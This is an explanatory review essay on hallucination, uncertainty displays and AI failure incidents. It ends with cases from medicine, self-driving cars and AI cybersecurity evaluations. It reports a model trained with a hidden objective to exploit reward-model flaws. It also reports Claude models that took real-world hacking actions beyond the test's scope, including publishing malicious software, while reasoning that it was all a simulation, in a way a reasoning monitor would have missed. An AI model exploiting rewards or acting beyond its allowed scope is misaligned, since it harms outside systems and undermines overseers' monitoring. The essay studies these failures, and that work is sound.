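The first explanation is statistical. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors chosen at random, and the task is to label each one valid or not. A language model can be used for this by labelling a statement valid if the model's probability of producing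 it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err is the share of the model's output that is false, and m is the share of statements it mislabels in the test, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration.

To see why, suppose the model mislabels a fraction f of the errors as valid. It gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least f of its output. Suppose it also mislabels a fraction g of the valid statements as errors, because it gives them probabilities at or below 1/|E|. If the model is calibrated, statements with probabilities this low make up about the same share of its output as of the training text, which is g. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that share, and the rest must be errors. Because the test is half valid statements and half errors, f + g = 2m, so errors make up at least about 2m − |V|/|E|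 of the model's output in total.

"Calibrated" here means only that statements above the cut-off make up the same share of the model's output as of the training text. This is a weaker condition than agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

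The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Someone who knows thousands of birthdays still cannot work out the next one. For such facts, if N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The model may well reproduce the facts it has seen once. Their share matters because, as in Good–Turing estimation, it estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already linked calibration to false statements of this kind, but without questions or "I don't know" answers.

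Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is weaker. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% with 100 million training examples, at least 7.7% with a million, and no minimum with 10,000.

The result still allows for a language model that produces no falsehoods. For example, a program could have a fixed list of questions and answers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would be miscalibrated in the sense above, because it would not imitate the training text. The bound therefore applies to models straight after pretraining, and developers can change a model's behaviour afterwards.

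The second explanation is that the problem persists because most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even an unlikely guess is better than abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who want to lead the rankings therefore have a reason to train their models to guess.

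They propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" none, but a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%.

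This change could reorder existing rankings. *Know2Guess* gives no credit for an honest "I don't know" on an answerable question, so it rewards guessing on four-fifths of its items. First-placed Qwen3.5-9B gave 419 right answers and 415 wrong ones, while third-placed Qwen3-8B gave 297 right and 258 wrong. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Qwen3-8B would lead by 39 points to 4, and Mistral would fall to −83. This is only an illustration, because the models were not told about a penalty, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

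### Replies and evidence on the grading argument

*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework has no notion of truth apart from the source of the documents. Under its definitions, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper can instead define errors as plausible falsehoods, but it has to assume that the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher with real text, which does contain falsehoods.

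The bound is proved, but the claim about grading is causal and needs experiments. Ren and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematical problems in two ways. Training on answerable problems alone left its accuracy on their mathematical test almost unchanged, at 72.7%, but cut its score for recognising its own limits from 23.3 to 13.3, and its score for recognising faulty questions from 68.6 to 21.4. The other method added unanswerable and extremely difficult problems. It gave one point for a correct answer or a correct uncertainty label, zero for labelling an ordinary problem "model uncertain", and minus one for anything else. Accuracy rose slightly, to 73.4%, and the score for recognising limits rose to 53.5. The comparison shows that a model can get better at recognising its limits without answering fewer questions correctly, but it does not isolate the effect of grading,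 because the two methods used different problems as well as different rewards.

Kirichenko and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They tested versions of one model saved at successive stages of training and found that the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers made the model worse at abstaining.

Barkan and colleagues' experiment with paid work suggests a limit to the proposal. Models earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, which is equivalent to a stated threshold of 50%, and they saw these terms in advance. GPT-4.1 still accepted nearly every task because it overestimated its chances of success. Stating a penalty in the instructions will not stop a model from guessing if the model is 80% confident in answers that are right half the time.

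## Experiments on explanations and displays of uncertainty

An overconfident model answers questions it should decline, so someone has to decide which answers to believe. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) proposed giving that person explanations, which would show what the model has learned, along with estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which would show what it hasn't learned.

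They had military coalitions in mind, where an analyst may have to use a partner's software without time to learn where it goes wrong. Their example is a program that identifies enemy vehicles in camera images. In one case, the explanation shows that the program focused on a vehicle's camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different types of vehicle, so she suspects that the label is wrong. In the other case, the enemy has begun using a new pattern that is missing from the training data and unknown to the analyst. The program reports high epistemic uncertainty, so she does not rely on the label. An explanation alone could mislead her here, because the program has learned nothing meaningful about such images.

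The first case has the same structure as the scanner mark example, and the second is closer to the new disease example. The explanation helps only if the analyst knows about camouflage, and the uncertainty estimate helps only if it rises on unfamiliar images. It may not rise, since the digit model was confident about pictures of clothing. Tomsett and colleagues called their example "somewhat contrived" and said that research on combining explanations with uncertainty estimates remained to be done.

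### Can people spot a planted cue?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on models with faults they had built in. As an example of such a fault in practice, they cite a model for detecting hip fractures that turned out to rely on the type of scanner.

The researchers used hand X-rays that show how far a child has developed, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

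They then checked that a model had really learned the cue. They took images that had no cue and that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and calculated

reliance = share of these images that the model now assigns to the cue's class

A model with a score above 85% counted as faulty, and one below 10% for every cue and class counted as normal. The researchers tested three types of explanation on both:

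- Heatmaps mark the pixels that most affected the output.
- Concept tests measure how much a class depends on something the examiner names and illustrates with sample images, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist".
- Training-example rankings list the training images that most affected the model's result on a given image.

They scored the heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays.

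| Comparison | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's heatmap of an image with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and normal models' heatmaps of images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

An examiner who suspects the tag can therefore confirm the suspicion by looking at a tagged image. The blur is hard to find even for someone looking for it. The second row represents an examiner who does not know the cue and sees only ordinary images. For the tag, three of the four methods scored 0.35–0.39, so the faulty model's maps looked different from the normal model's. But an examiner normally has only one model and cannot make this comparison, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

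Heatmaps also gave false alarms. A normal model's heatmaps for tagged hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.46–0.61 to the ideal map for a faulty model. They tended to highlight the tag even though the normal model ignored it. A radiologist who saw a scanner mark highlighted would have good reason to investigate, but would still need to remove the mark and see whether the model's answer changed.

Concept tests detected the tag and the stripes when the examiner named them, but detected the blur less reliably. When the examiner tested only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results for faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. Training-example rankings likewise depended on the examiner choosing an image that contained the cue.

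The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed models. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using a model. One of the two groups received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
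|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received both a warning and concept tests rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That is a little harsh, because unwarned people who saw heatmaps or concept tests rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Still, a neutral rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from buying a tool, although it might lead someone to ask for another test.

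The warning mainly directed people's attention. Everyone in the study presumably knew already that a tag on a photograph is unrelated to a dog's breed, but most did not use that knowledge until somebody told them to look for false cues.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply also published in 2022, is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective. The score measures the information in the explanations, however, and a person might still overlook a difference that it detects.

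Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, suggests starting from people's knowledge instead. Anyone can guess that a model which has seen cows only on grass may fail on a cow at the beach. He recommends asking who appears in the data, and when, where and why it was collected. A radiographer asked where the X-ray tool's data was collected would probably mention the portable scanners. The developers could then run a concept test on the mark. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations work best in this situation.

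### An audit for a hidden objective

Examiners can sometimes find a fault without a hint if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that were described only in the documents. Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

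Three teams had the model's internal numbers and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label.

The auditors did better than the unwarned participants did with the dog-breed models, but they were specialists who knew to look for flaws. The comparison between teams also cannot separate the value of seeing inside the model from that of reading its training data, which included documents describing the flaws in words. A hospital's image collection contains no document explaining that the scanner mark is associated with sicker patients, so its auditors would still need someone who knew the ward.

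### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most users have no time for an audit. They see one answer, perhaps with an explanation, and have to accept or reject it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a weakness in earlier experiments on such decisions. Explanations had often made people more accurate, but the model alone was more accurate still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone scored 87%.

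The researchers chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people online. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

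On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the model scored 84%, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two, even when a person had written them. People still liked the better explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one version of the human-written explanations found the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and confidence.

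Explaining the model's preferred answer made people more likely to accept that answer, whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, this raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, which the averages do not show.

Book reviews were an exception: explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the model's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already see that these answers were wrong, which would support the idea that explanations help viewers who have the missing knowledge. But elsewhere in the paper they write that the model's mistakes overlapped more with people's own mistakes on book reviews than on the other tasks, so this is weak evidence.

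The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which argued for the two most likely answers when the model's confidence was low and for only one when it was high. People were less likely to follow the model's unsure answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest this was partly because people still had to find the errors the model made with high confidence without help.

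Their data provide little evidence about confident errors, because there were so few. The model made eight mistakes on each set of reviews, seven of them in the less confident half. This helps explain why a simple confidence figure was so useful, but such a figure would not help with errors like the scanner-mark one.

The paper also mentions a success from medicine, where doctors could read the rules of a simple model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model had learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk, and the doctors knew enough medicine to find this suspicious. Because the explanation covered the whole model instead of one patient, they did not have to come across a revealing case first.

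### What language models know and what people think they know

Language models usually answer in fluent prose with no confidence figure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across the main experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

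The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. They used two measures. Calibration error sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. The other measure is AUROC, applied here to telling right answers from wrong ones.

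| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal numbers contained useful information. People's calibration error was also much higher than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much.

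In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. As one would hope, people put more trust in answers that began with more confident wording. They also put more trust in longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then kept only responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Among these responses, both gaps between people and models narrowed. This is a reasonable simulation, but no group of participants used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

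Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had learned which of the model's answers to doubt, but they didn't know the correct ones. A radiologist who doubts the X-ray tool can order a scan or ask a colleague, so better wording might help her more than it helped people who had to guess.

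The models in this study are old, but the limit on what a display can convey remains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews several methods of estimating confidence and finds AUROCs of about 0.70–0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce this to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. Even a reader who understood the model's confidence perfectly would face the same trade-off.

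More recent evidence also supports hedging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested 210 people who had to accept or question an AI partner's moves on a board. Hedged messages were among the conditions that led to the best decisions, but people found these exchanges the least fluent. People who received generic messages accepted almost everything and found the exchange the most fluent. This is a problem for developers who train models on users' preferences. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such training may be one reason why models write overconfident explanations.

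### Sets of possible answers

A model can also express doubt by giving several answers. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how many. Suppose an X-ray tool picks from four diagnoses. The developers run it on labelled images that they did not use for training and calculate a score for each:

score = 1 − probability the tool gave to the correct diagnosis

The tool scores each diagnosis as one minus the probability it gives that diagnosis. Developers choose a threshold, say 0.75, so that about 95% of the correct diagnoses in a set of labelled images score below it. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis that scores below 0.75, meaning every diagnosis with a probability above 25%. If it gives pneumonia 60% and fluid in the lungs 30%, it lists both. If it gives pneumonia 97%, it lists only pneumonia. If new patients resemble those in the labelled images, the list contains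 the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time on average.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of such lists with 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

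People were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of three on all three tasks. The differences were between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized. On the emotions task, for instance, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with lists of three. Conformal lists helped most when they contained a single answer. They did not consistently make people faster.

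The trial is good evidence that people can use a model's uncertainty. But on two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help, a weakness that Bansal and colleagues found in earlier work. On the emotions task, the model alone scored 67.2%. The trial also had no group that saw one answer with a confidence figure, so it cannot show that a list is better than that simpler display.

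In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, with no help, with the top answer and its confidence, with the top ten answers and their confidences, or with a conformal list. On ordinary photographs, conformal lists were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on photographs that the researchers had distorted with heavy blur, snow or frost, especially when the lists were short.

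The mixed results may be due to the confidence figures, which Cresswell and colleagues did not show to any group. The number of possible labels may also matter, because some lists in the second experiment were very long. A more basic difficulty, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), is that it is unclear how a person should best use such a list. The 95% guarantee is an average over many cases, and the list does not show which entry is most likely.

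Zhang and colleagues use the term "unknown unknowns" when they describe the distorted photographs, but the correct label, such as "dog" for a blurred dog, was still available. Their positive result therefore applies to cases like the blurred X-ray. For a patient with a new disease, no list of existing diagnoses can contain the right one. For the patient with the broken hip, a tool that gives pneumonia 94% would list only pneumonia, and people find single-item lists the most useful.

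### Showing why the model is unsure

Tomsett and colleagues wanted displays to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and clinicians seem to want this too. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians about AI systems that prescribe medicines and pass uncertain cases to a person. When several treatments were reasonable and the evidence did not favour one, the clinicians preferred a summary of the options. When the system had seen too few similar patients, their preference shifted towards seeing no recommendation.

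The reasoning behind the second choice is sensible, since a recommendation with little basis could influence a busy doctor even if it came with a warning. But the survey asked what clinicians would prefer and did not measure their decisions. The questions also specified which kind of uncertainty the clinicians faced. A real system would have to determine this, and the usual formula applied to one model gives nearly the same ranking for both kinds.

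A few studies combine explanation and uncertainty in one display. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 people to judge models that read handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw a map of the whole data set, which marked where a model was uncertain and gave examples. One model was uncertain about badly written digits, as it should be, and another was uncertain about clear ones. The design suits the question well because anyone who can read digits has the knowledge to spot the difference. However, the study measured trust and satisfaction, and people can trust a display without making better decisions.

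*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) applies a combined display in a workplace, using a prototype that its designers developed with experts. It reports that differences in users' understanding of statistics remain an obstacle.

### Does it matter who has the missing knowledge?

The experiments reached different cells. In the table, the knower is the person who receives the help.

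| Help | Where the problem began | Where it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Concept test with a warning | Unknown unknown, though the person knew that such a cue was irrelevant | Known known, if the cue was visible |
| Heatmap or concept test without a warning | The same | Mild doubt at most |
| Audit with internal access and training data | Unknown unknown | Known known |
| Explanation beside a single answer | Mostly the model's less confident errors | No better than with a confidence figure |
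| Wording matched to confidence | Known unknown for the model only | Known unknown for the reader too |
| Conformal list | Known unknown for the model only | Known unknown with fewer possibilities, or the right answer |

Explanations are more likely to turn unknown knowns into known ones when the viewer has the missing knowledge, as the doctors who read the rule about asthma did, but the evidence suggests that this knowledge is not enough. The viewer also has to see a revealing case or rule and think of questioning it, and the explanation has to add information. A radiologist could learn something new about the tool from a heatmap of the scanner mark, whereas a highlighted phrase in a beer review mostly repeats what people could have read for themselves.

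By contrast, explanations plausibly do little when nobody has the relevant knowledge, but this is largely untested because the researchers in all of these experiments knew the right answers or had planted the fault themselves. The closest evidence comes from people who lacked the relevant expertise. A better display helped them judge when to doubt but did not improve their answers.

A more direct test would show the same heatmaps to radiologists who know the portable scanner and to temporary doctors who have never seen it. Steyvers and colleagues compared people by expertise. With GPT-3.5, those who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% had an AUROC of 0.60, and the others had 0.58, a difference that may be due to chance. But these were self-ratings, and a doctor who has never seen the scanner would not know that she was missing anything.

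## Incidents in deployed and tested systems

The next four cases involve faults that nobody introduced on purpose. The investigators did not use the four cells to describe them, so the classifications here are an outside interpretation of their findings.

### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors found this rule suspicious, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana,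 Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained how it arose.

The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low. Scoring the model on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022) points out in a set of slides that such a model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The model could therefore pass verification for both uses but fail validation for choosing treatment.

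The doctors who sent these patients to intensive care knew why they survived, but the pattern was apparently an unknown unknown to the developers until they read the rule. Relative to the model, it was an unknown known in the sense used by the machine learning papers. The data set that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed records 46 facts about each patient, none of them about treatment.

The developers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have removed it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks anyway because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment and so looked safer than they were. Having found one hidden pattern, the developers knew there could be others they had not identified, which made these a known unknown. The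 project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the developers could correct it by changing one number.

Caruana and colleagues then trained a newer readable model on 9,847 of the patients. It adds up a separate score for each fact about a patient and for a few pairs of facts, so a doctor can inspect each score as a graph and delete it if it looks wrong. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, which the 1990s study had not recognised. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive treatment explained these patterns too, but had not confirmed it. If they are right, the original developers' caution was justified. However, the 1990s project also had readable models, so readability did not ensure that anyone noticed every odd pattern.

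### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The operator, who was there to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified the woman and predicted her path.

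| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
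| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane, but it had no such assumption for an unknown object or for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. According to the main report, however, the software might have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

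The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms were common in a system still under development. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, to avoid interference between the two sets of radar.

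Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. Classifying this hazard once for all of Uber would hide differences between the operators, the software and the engineers. The hazard was a known known for the operators and their trainers but an unknown known for the software. For the engineers who wrote the prediction software, it would be an unknown unknown if they overlooked jaywalkers, or a known unknown if they left the problem for a later version.

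The changing labels were also a sign that the classification was uncertain. The software could have used them to flag a known unknown, but it was not designed to respond cautiously to that uncertainty. It ignored an unknown object unless the object was directly in the car's path.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the videos from the operator-facing cameras. The four cells cover little of this because they classify what people know, not how they act on it. Uber knew that its software could fail and relied on the operator to step in, but didn't check that this safeguard worked.

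Uber later changed the software to account for jaywalkers, keep an object's history when its label changes, and brake without the delay. When Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew how the crash had happened, so this result is reassuring about that crash but less so about others.

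### Driverless taxis and school buses

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo explains why its driverless taxis passed stopped school buses. The cars stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again too early.

An older software feature moved a car out of the way if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. This change sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the older feature moved the car.

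Of the four cases, this is the clearest unknown unknown for developers. They knew that cars must wait for school buses, and they had written both pieces of software, but nobody seems to have foreseen the combined effect. It fits the subcategory Smithson accepted, an unforeseen relationship between known things.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars by 17 November, and on 2 December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

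Waymo's update may not have fully corrected the problem. CBT News reported that the Austin school district had counted five more violations in November and one on 1 December. Some of the November violations may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the December violation came after Waymo had finished updating its cars.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

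The software handled this known unknown as researchers on abstention recommend, by stopping and passing the question to a person. The person's wrong answer then replaced reasonable uncertainty with a false conclusion. A hospital that sends its tool's uncertain X-rays to a radiologist likewise depends on the radiologist being right.

In November 2026 the regulator began to review whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). If the review finds that the update was inadequate, Waymo was also mistaken about its own repair.

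How a failure is classified depends partly on what counts as one failure. "Waymo cars pass stopped school buses" has been a known known since the autumn of 2025, but the behavior has had at least two separate causes. At the end of November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles for related problems. One recall was issued because cars entered closed freeway lanes, and the other because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

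In an earlier recall, the software had the information it needed but responded badly to it, a failure that the cells do not describe well. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected a flooded lane on a high-speed road and slowed down, but did not necessarily stop.

### A test with a live internet connection

AI companies test their language models' hacking ability by asking them to break into an invented organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during such tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a longer analysis of the first three, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it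 had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

By the literal definitions, this was an unknown unknown for the people running the tests. But if they had filled in the four cells beforehand, they would have put "the test has no internet access" under known knowns. Smithson calls this a false conviction, and the four cells have no separate place for a false belief that someone takes as known.

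Someone could have found this fault by checking the connection, without imagination or an outsider's knowledge. The two 2018 papers assign verification to known knowns, so the classification could have helped a team that applied it to the test setup as well as the model, unless the team took "known" to mean "no need to check".

The models' own false beliefs are harder to classify. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the information from that session, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its steps. The model had explained away evidence that it could recognise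 in isolation.

In July, Anthropic said that the models apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. By September, it considered the model's reasoning biased towards continuing the task, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs. The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

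The researchers also reran parts of the Mythos 5 session with stronger evidence that the systems were real. At one point in the session, this raised the share of runs in which the model's output stated that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Judging by its output, the model's false belief had become a known unknown without changing its behaviour, so the false belief explains only part of what went wrong. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model searched for a simulated way to continue in 22% of runs.

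The false belief that nothing was real could also mislead a safeguard. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of danger, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to the same conclusion.

The developers also had an ordinary unknown unknown. They had never tested a model on an exercise that had no intended solution within its limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. One incident can therefore involve gaps in several cells of the taxonomy.

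### Why failures look foreseeable afterwards

The table shows how the main gap in each case changed cell for the developers.

| What someone needed to know | Who knew it beforehand | Developers' cell beforehand | Developers' cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care is why asthma patients survive | Doctors | Unknown unknown | Known known |
| People cross away from crosswalks | Operators and their trainers | Known or unknown unknown, depending on the engineers | Known known |
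| Two pieces of software interact badly near school buses | Apparently nobody | Unknown unknown | Known known, though other causes remained |
| The test has internet access | Apparently nobody running it | A false belief, held as a known known | Known known |

Investigators can describe a failure only after they find out about it, so every gap is a known known by the time it is reported. Readers of an incident report therefore learn what went wrong before they consider what the developers could have known.

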